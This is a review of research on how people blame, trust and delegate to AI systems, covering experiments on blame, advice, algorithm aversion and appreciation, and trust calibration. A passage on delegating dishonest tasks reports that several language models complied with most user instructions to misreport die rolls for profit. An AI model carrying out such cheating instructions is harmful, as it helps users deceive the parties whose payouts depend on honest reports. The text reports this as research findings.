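Mind perception and blame probably do not have even a moderate link, because the confidence intervals for their near-zero correlations rule out anything above about 0.26. Two-thirds of the jurors gave everyday AI the lowest possible score for both feeling pain and feeling pleasure, which left little variation that could have predicted blame.

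### When one percentage point decides the payout

Under the simplest rules, the victim's own fault reduces the compensation, and each defendant pays only for their own share. Suppose the manuscript leak cost its author $100,000. If the juror had assigned all of the AI's fault in the example above to the company, the author would receive $90,000, including $55,000 from the company. Under the juror's actual second verdict, the author would receive $75,000, with only $30,000 from the company. The other $45,000 would have to come from the editor, who may be unable to pay that much.

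Some American rules have thresholds, which Nguyen and colleagues call liability cliffs. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing. A milder version bars compensation only for victims with at least 50% of the fault. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault, even if that defendant's share is 1%. A modified version allows this only against a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

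In the last phase of the experiment, two-thirds of the jurors learned one of these threshold rules and the rest learned only the simple ones. A live calculator showed everyone what their percentages would mean in dollars. The researchers expected jurors to adjust their findings to get the victim more money.

Among jurors who had learned a threshold rule, only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favor. In the comparison group, where jurors did not know the thresholds existed, 3 of 131 verdicts (2.3%) crossed them. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. With all four combined, learning a threshold rule made a verdict on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (p = 0.036).

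Some jurors had little opportunity to cross the threshold for compensation. For example, only 23% of the relevant verdicts started in the range that the researchers considered suitable for testing contributory negligence. The jurors who did cross the threshold never mentioned the money. One lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had assured the editor that the manuscript would be safe, a detail that was not in the case.

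Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The author in the example could then collect the full $75,000 from the company, but not the $15,000 lost because the juror assigned the author more fault. The researchers also argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in an innocent company to help a victim. Their estimate of the rule's effect was indeed close to zero, at 0.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval of −6.4 to 7.5 means a modest effect remains possible.

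### Acting on an AI's advice

Blame can also move from a person to an AI that influenced them, so people who behave badly on an AI's advice may be punished less. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra tested this with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025).

In the experiment, decision makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either another person or the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned about any advice each decision maker had received and the choice they had made. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision maker. The table shows the average number of points they spent to punish the selfish choice.

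| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

People who acted selfishly without advice received 5.41 points of punishment. Following selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. For selfish advice, the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point.

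The same participants also divided responsibility between the decision maker and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the decision maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). For selfish choices that followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 with a human adviser and 35.7 with an AI. People who followed an AI's advice thus seemed slightly more responsible than those who followed a human's, but participants did not pay more to punish them. Leib and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

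Each participant judged every combination of advice and choice, so some may have noticed that only the adviser had changed and decided to be consistent. Participants also did not read the advice itself. People might excuse a user more if they read a long conversation in which a chatbot wears down the user's objections than if they see a label showing that an AI recommended option A.

### Delegating to a machine

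A person who delegates a task gives up some control over it, while a person who takes advice still makes the final choice. After AirBerlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's domestic fares in Germany rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of the German competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid punishment by delegating a task to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was a fellow participant for about half of them and, for the others, an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants also stated how much they would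 add to or deduct from the decision maker's pay, up to €4, for each possible decision and result.

| How the bonus was lost | Human agent available | Machine agent available |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker's own error | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| Agent's error after delegation | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

On average, participants rewarded even failures. They gave significantly more to people who had delegated to a machine that failed than to people who had failed by themselves (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human who failed did not significantly increase the reward. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto machines but not onto other people.

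The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They tested each column separately and did not report a test of whether the benefit of delegating was larger in one than in the other. Participants also gave €0.32 more for a machine's success than for a decision maker's own, but the difference was not significant. They may have liked the decision to use the machine, whatever the outcome. In Bigman's study of a discrimination lawsuit, participants also considered a company less liable when an algorithm had screened the applicants. But they were judging whether the company had acted with prejudice, whereas nobody in the puzzle experiment had meant to fail.

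If people expect machines to shield them from blame, they should delegate to machines more often than to other people. In the puzzle experiment, 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to another person, but the difference was not significant. The number of mistakes people thought they had made did predict whether they delegated. They seem to have been trying to get the other participant a bonus rather than protect themselves.

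People may still use a machine to avoid feeling dishonest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten die rolls that they saw in private, with more pay for higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

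- About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6".
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to tell the machine to lie. In a second study with 801 people, delegation was optional, and the researchers expected more people to choose it when they could give vague instructions. About half delegated whichever method was available, so the chance to be vague did not make delegation more common, though people took advantage of it once they had delegated. Neither study measured whether observers would blame people less when their instructions were vague.

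When people could write instructions in ordinary language, they were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a human. Humans often refused instructions to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. Warnings made the models comply less, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions.

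## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In the delegation experiments, about half the participants handed their task to a machine when they could. Psychologists have studied such choices since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as parole violations better than people did. The experts he compared with the formulas were skeptical. Later experiments found that people sometimes avoid an algorithm that would serve them better, and sometimes trust an algorithm more than a person who gives the same advice.

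### What counts as aversion or appreciation

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, so identifying it requires comparing their performance. Suppose the firm with the deleted client records goes back to having an employee tidy its shared drive. The firm is showing algorithm aversion if employees lose important files twice as often as the AI agent and the losses are equally serious, but it is sensibly avoiding a worse tool if employees lose files half as often. The firm probably knows neither rate, so an observer can't tell which it is.

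Many researchers use the term more loosely. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes the strict meaning from "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human to an algorithm without clear evidence about which performs better.

Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm than from a person. To measure it, researchers have to keep the advice identical and change only its stated source, since people might otherwise favor the algorithm because its advice is better. Appreciation differs from automation bias, which is following a system's output without adequate checking, because someone can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little.

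### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which made the term widely known, reports five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and used application data, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how well real students had done in an MBA program. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

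The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results. Another saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third saw both sets of predictions, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

In the group that saw both, the model's practice predictions were more accurate than participants' own, with an average error of 23 percentiles rather than 27. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The same happened in two studies in which participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

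Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's predictions, and for 83% of them the model's were more accurate. These 741 people were still among the least likely to choose the model. When the analysis included only those who saw the model outperform the human, the effect was statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test it.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In four of their studies, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model every time, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human only once.

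People also started with high expectations. In the largest study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It got 6 right. This is stronger evidence of high expectations than Jones-Jang and Park's ratings of AI surgeons and jurors, which participants gave only after reading about a failure.

But participants also expected too much of themselves. Those who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15 states exactly right, half the estimate of those who had seen no results. Similarly, those who had seen their own results expected to get 8 states right themselves, compared with 17 for those who hadn't. On this measure, people learned about as much from their own mistakes as from the model's. The evidence that they treat the two differently comes mainly from their confidence ratings and bets.

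One possible reason is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. An error matters more if it is likely to happen again. The researchers did not test whether this belief affected their choices.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied how far people change their minds when they receive advice. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers calculated the weight each person gave to the advice:

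Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds and then changed their answer to 174 moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gave it a weight of 0.45.

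In two more experiments, participants predicted where songs would rank in the American charts and how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a potential date. The advice was always an average of many earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to a simple algorithm.

| Task | Weight when advice came from "people" | Weight when it came from "an algorithm" |
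|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give the algorithm less weight, not more.

Participants still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people learned that the advice they received came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the person a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm a weight of 1, but they gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34.

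Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from human forecasters, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

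The professionals relied on their own judgment and did not prefer human advice, so this isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The accuracy finding is also fragile because it rests on three forecasts. In one of them, the advised probability was 12%, and the event happened.

### Why both findings can be true

These two sets of experiments can be reconciled because they examine different moments. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Dietvorst's participants also either preferred the model or were about evenly split before they saw its results. People can therefore appreciate an algorithm at first and become averse to it once they see it make mistakes.

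Logg and colleagues checked this by repeating the airline task with 403 people and no information about past accuracy. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% based their bonus on the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst's studies people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

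Mistakes do not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people continued to favor a computer's arguments on logic problems after the computer had made errors. Whether one system's mistakes reduce trust in other AI systems is a separate question.

### Giving people some control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), the same team tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. They asked 288 participants to predict students' scores on a math test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

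A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control they needed.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's predictions probably valued having a say more than the corrections it let them make. Anyone who expects to spot some of the model's errors has good reason to want this option, but a change of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5. People who had the option changed the predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average. In both experiments, they also ended up with more accurate predictions, because more of them used the model.

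*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. 51% of participants chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 74% chose it when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. Some participants also saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the predictions. The charts made little difference, as 64% chose the model with them and 60% without them, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts.

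The firm might therefore accept an AI agent more readily if an employee could remove a few items from its list of files to delete. But the employee might not notice the client records on the list.

### A small average preference for humans

The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found that, on average, people responded less favorably to AI than to humans (Cohen's d = −0.21). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

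If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of −0.21 would put the AI about 0.3 points below the human. If ratings follow a bell curve, and one random person rates an AI while another rates a human doing the same job, the human gets the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

Responses also varied widely around the average. People responded more negatively to robots than to AI assistants or plain algorithms, and more negatively to AI in transportation and public safety than in business and management. Responses, especially judgments of competence, became less negative over time, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the resistance may come from how researchers measure it.

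The trend over time compares different experiments, and the newer ones may cover different tasks and kinds of AI, which could account for some of the change. Zehnle and colleagues keep their data open to new results, so researchers can use later studies to test whether the trend continues. In *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results from more than 119,000 people, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) also found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI. But the two meta-analyses probably share some experiments, so they are not fully independent.

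Li and colleagues argue that what people want from an AI depends on whether they see it as a tool or as an agent that makes decisions. They predicted, for example, that having to supervise an AI closely would make it less attractive as a tool, because it saves less effort, but more attractive as an agent, because the user feels in control.

### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, try to explain why preferences for AI vary so much between tasks. According to their capability–personalization framework, people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and the task doesn't need personal treatment.

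The researchers tested this with 442 results from 163 studies and 82,078 people. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50). If one rating of AI and one of a human were picked at random, the AI's would be higher about 58% of the time when both conditions held, and the human's would be higher about 64% of the time when they didn't.

The table divides the tasks into all four combinations. It uses an analysis from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that leaves out eight extreme results. The prediction interval is the range that should contain the results of about 80% of similar new studies.

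| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Example | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Forecasting a product's sales | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | Diagnosing skin cancer | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | Comforting a grieving person | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | Running an experiment with volunteers | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

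The examples of sales forecasting, skin cancer diagnosis and running an experiment come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*; the grieving person is an added illustration. People are happy to use AI for a sales forecast because it depends on finding patterns in past data and no customer needs individual attention. An AI may diagnose skin cancer as well as a doctor or better, but patients want someone to consider their particular case. A grieving person also wants personal attention, and may doubt that an AI can give comfort. Running an experiment mostly means treating every volunteer the same way, so people's objection is that the AI seems less competent.

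Only the skin cancer example is clearly algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Qin and colleagues count any preference for a human as aversion, including in tasks where the AI seems less capable. If the AI really is less capable, people are right to prefer the human.

The framework also describes averages better than individual cases. The first prediction interval includes negative values, so some new studies of capable AI doing impersonal tasks should still find that people prefer humans. The skin cancer row, which is the main evidence that personal treatment matters even when AI is capable, is based on only 14 samples of participants.

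A bigger problem is that coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personal treatment the task needed. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter may see ranking résumés as an impersonal job that AI does well, while the applicants see it as very personal, so a single rating for the task cannot represent both views.

Such ratings also go out of date. The studies in the meta-analysis appeared between 2000 and 2022, and a coder may credit AI with abilities that participants in 2001 would not have expected. Tasks will also change category as AI improves. If people come to see AI as better than humans at running experiments, the framework predicts that they will start to prefer it for that job. It predicts no such change for diagnosing skin cancer unless people also stop wanting personal treatment.

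Two of these meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, while Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. The teams may have included different tasks and measures, but neither result is a safe basis for a general rule.

### What people say and what they choose

People's stated opinions of AI do not always match their choices. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behavior. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen a model's results said they were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most bet on the human.

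In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) looked for a similar mismatch in the output of language models. They first prompted eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

They then showed each model ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the true results, and asked it to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, but when the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time.

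The pattern changed when the researchers repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. These models gave humans and algorithms similar trust ratings on average, and were better at betting on the stronger predictor. Their ratings favored algorithms slightly more than their bets did, the reverse of the earlier result.

One test asked for an opinion and the other for a choice, but they also differed in that only the betting test included a record of past performance, which may explain part of the mismatch. The results also do not show how people choose between a colleague and a current AI agent. They matter because people ask chatbots for help with such decisions, and AI agents increasingly have to decide whether to rely on a person or another program. A bias in the model's output could affect the choice even if the user has no preference.

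### Preferring an AI and still blaming it

Preferring that an AI do a task in future is different from judging who was at fault for something that has already happened. A patient might choose an AI-controlled operation because it has a lower death rate but, if the AI injures her, still blame it more than she would have blamed a surgeon. In Franklin's research on car crashes, people who trusted automated cars more also blamed them slightly more.

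Participants in Bigman's study disliked a company's use of an algorithm to screen job applicants, but they were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people will forgive an admissions committee more readily than an admissions algorithm for the same error. In their experiments, participants placed bets and rated their confidence, and the only consequence of an error was a smaller bonus. The experiments did not measure forgiveness or blame. Someone who stops using a model after it makes a mistake may simply think it is inaccurate.

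Aversion may still affect who gets blamed, because someone has to decide to use the AI. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. After the client records disappear, the manager who gave the AI agent access to the drive might therefore face more criticism than one who gave the job to an employee, even if the agent had the better track record.

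## Calibrated trust and what people infer from errors

After the office agent deletes the client records, the manager must decide which jobs, if any, to give it next. One error is weak evidence, so her decision will depend on what she infers from it. She might conclude that this agent is bad at choosing files to delete, or that no AI agent is safe to use for anything.

### Trust that matches the system

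*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so someone with calibrated trust in a bad system will trust it very little.

Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both can cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

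Trust can also match an agent's average success rate but be wrong for each kind of task. Suppose the office agent splits its time evenly between sorting files and deciding which ones are safe to delete, and the manager expects the same success rate for both even though the agent is better at one.

| Job | Agent's success rate | Manager's expectation | Error in her trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting files | 95% | 75% | 20 points too low |
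| Choosing files to delete | 55% | 75% | 20 points too high |
| Average | 75% | 75% | None |

The manager will waste time checking the sorting and will not check the deletions enough. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity, meaning she trusts the system equally in everything it does. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. If the manager would expect about 75% from almost any agent, good or bad, her trust has poor resolution.

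Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the use of a system, and people can rely on a system they don't fully trust. In interviews reported in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people who felt that AI had expanded what they could do kept using it much as before, even after serious errors. One of them, a medical student who had received faulty investment advice from a chatbot, said "It isn't supposed to be reliable," so his continued use is not evidence of overtrust.

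### Why easy mistakes look so bad

People often have to predict how an AI will do on one task after seeing it attempt another. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people make these predictions with a method that works for humans, assuming that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

To illustrate the method, suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 70% and 15% right. A weak student is six times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy question (30% against 5%), so failing one suggests that the student is weak. Failing a hard question is weaker evidence, because strong students also fail many of them. A correct answer is more informative on a hard question, which a strong student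 is four times as likely as a weak one to get right. The table shows what a teacher should believe after seeing one answer.

| What the teacher saw | Chance that the student is strong | Chance of getting another hard question right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 38% |
| Mistake on an easy question | 14% | 21% |
| Mistake on a hard question | 32% | 29% |
| Success on an easy question | 58% | 41% |
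| Success on a hard question | 80% | 51% |

This reasoning is sound for students, but it fails if what is hard for an AI differs from what is hard for humans. If an AI gets two-thirds of questions right at every level of human difficulty, people can learn no more about its ability from a mistake on an easy question than from a mistake on a hard one. People may also project only partly, so that their estimate of how hard a task is for the AI falls somewhere between the truth and how hard the task is for humans.

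### Predicting an AI's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured how hard each question was for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, and its success was unrelated to how hard the questions were for humans.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on some of the questions. Like the manager's trust in the office agent, their trust in ChatGPT was accurate only on average. The average prediction was 80%, very close to the actual success rate, but people expected about 90% on the easiest questions, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

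Participants also revised a prediction after learning how ChatGPT had done on one other question. As the theory predicts, a hard success raised their expectations more than an easy one, and an easy mistake lowered them more than a hard one. The researchers' estimates imply that whether the question was easy or hard changed people's predictions by about 13 percentage points after a success, but only about 5 after a mistake.

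Another experiment tested whether projection leads people to give tasks to the wrong party. Humans were right 78% of the time on a set of easy questions and 23% of the time on a set of hard ones. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. The table shows how many correct answers to expect from ten questions of each type.

| Who answers | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
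| Humans answer all | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI answers all | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans answer easy, AI answers hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Participants first practiced on 60 questions, giving each one to a human or the AI and seeing whether the answer was right. They then chose who would answer ten more of each type. According to the theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI cannot settle on the best split. Once they see the AI beat humans on the hard questions, they infer that it is more capable and expect it to do better on the easy ones too.

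The researchers expected people to project more when an AI seems human. They introduced the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and to 58 others as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

The difference in choosing the best split is less certain than the difference in using the AI for everything. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description reduced the share who used the AI for everything but did not lead more people to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many of those participants had misjudged which questions humans find hard, so they labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI, but the difference in using it for everything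 remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Using the AI for everything was also a small error, reducing the score by only 1.2 correct answers out of 20.

The finding is about how people reason and applies to any AI whose strengths and weaknesses differ from humans'. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its scores don't measure what AI can do now.

### Useless answers and strange answers

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field study with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. When the match fails, the parent gets a good answer to a different question. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but it is a much more understandable mistake.

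The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. Half the participants saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given, and the other half saw stranger ones. Other parents had already rated the two kinds of useless answer as equally unhelpful.

Trust fell 75% further among people who saw the strange answers. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of this group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

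A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem badly confused. When Dewey gives such an answer, the matching has failed, which seldom happens. However, Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works, and what they know about people may be their best starting point.

Failures on easy tasks do not always put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures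 on complex ones, a difference that was not significant. In a questionnaire, though, failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' expectations of AI slightly more.

The results may differ because these participants saw ten attempts, which may have been enough to learn where the tool failed. People in the mathematics experiment saw only one answer before revising their predictions. The diagrams also had only three to seven parts each, so even the simple failures may not have looked absurd.

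In two forecasting experiments from *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), people's preference for a human forecaster disappeared as the AI's error became smaller.

### When one AI's failure counts against another

A person who reads that one AI failed may also lose trust in a different AI. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) call it algorithmic transference when people generalize more from one AI to another than from one person to another. Their paper, *Algorithmic Transference*, reports 13 studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 people.

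In the first study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The story blamed the cut on either an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm or person, working for Kentucky, was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of about the same size, using other stories, in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

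The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans. Psychologists have long found that people think members of groups they don't belong to are similar to one another, and participants saw algorithms as such a group. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the effect. How participants scored on a test of AI knowledge made no difference.

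In a further experiment, researchers tried to make the algorithms seem less similar. They told some of the 403 participants that different states use different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. Participants who weren't told this rated the second algorithm more likely to fail than the second person (5.28 against 4.39). Among those who were told, the gap almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). This is better evidence for the explanation than the statistical analysis, because the researchers changed the belief instead of just measuring it.

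Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the ratings do not show what participants would have expected without one. They might already have thought algorithms were more error-prone. But in the last two experiments, all participants were told that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong. General suspicion of algorithms also would not explain why the gap closed when the algorithms seemed different from one another.

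Transference may discourage people from claiming help. Parents who read about an algorithm's failure and expected another algorithm to calculate a family benefit were less willing to apply for it than parents who read about a human's failure and expected a human to calculate it. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. In another study, the effect on failure ratings disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. That reassurance is justified only if the person catches the algorithm's errors.

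*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason. In four experiments, people again generalized more from AI errors than from comparable human ones, seemingly because they believed AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. This belief explains why someone would expect the same AI to fail again. But expecting a different AI to fail probably also requires something like Longoni's finding, with people seeing the inability to learn as a trait that all AI shares.

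### When generalizing makes sense

Whether it is reasonable to generalize depends on what the systems share and what caused the error. Suppose two firms use agents built on the same language model. If the first firm's agent deleted the records because the model took "old" to mean "unneeded", the second firm has good reason to worry. If it deleted them because an employee had given it the wrong instructions, the error is weak evidence about the second firm's agent.

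Longoni and colleagues think people are often wrong to generalize about government systems, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. But systems from different makers can fail in similar ways. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes a 2023 analysis led by Rishi Bommasani, which found that separately deployed models tended to fail the same people.

An applicant wrongly rejected by one hiring algorithm may be right to expect trouble from the next one, but would have much less reason to conclude that an AI cannot forecast sales. The belief that AI cannot learn is partly right, since a deployed system may repeat an error indefinitely, but its maker can correct the error for every user at once. Someone who judges an updated system by a failure from two years ago could therefore distrust it without good reason.

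### How stated confidence affects trust

An AI could help people calibrate their trust by stating how sure it is of each answer. For this to work, its stated confidence must be accurate, so that answers it marks as 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. Language models have often stated their confidence inaccurately. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which models writing in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty, and finds that people rely too much on overconfident answers in other languages too.

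An AI's stated confidence can affect people's confidence in their own decisions more than its accuracy does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice and rated their confidence out of 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference (5.8 against 5.7). Both effects are small, and they don't show whether people followed the advice.

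*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions alongside an AI, its confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question were more useful and increased appropriate switching by 12%.

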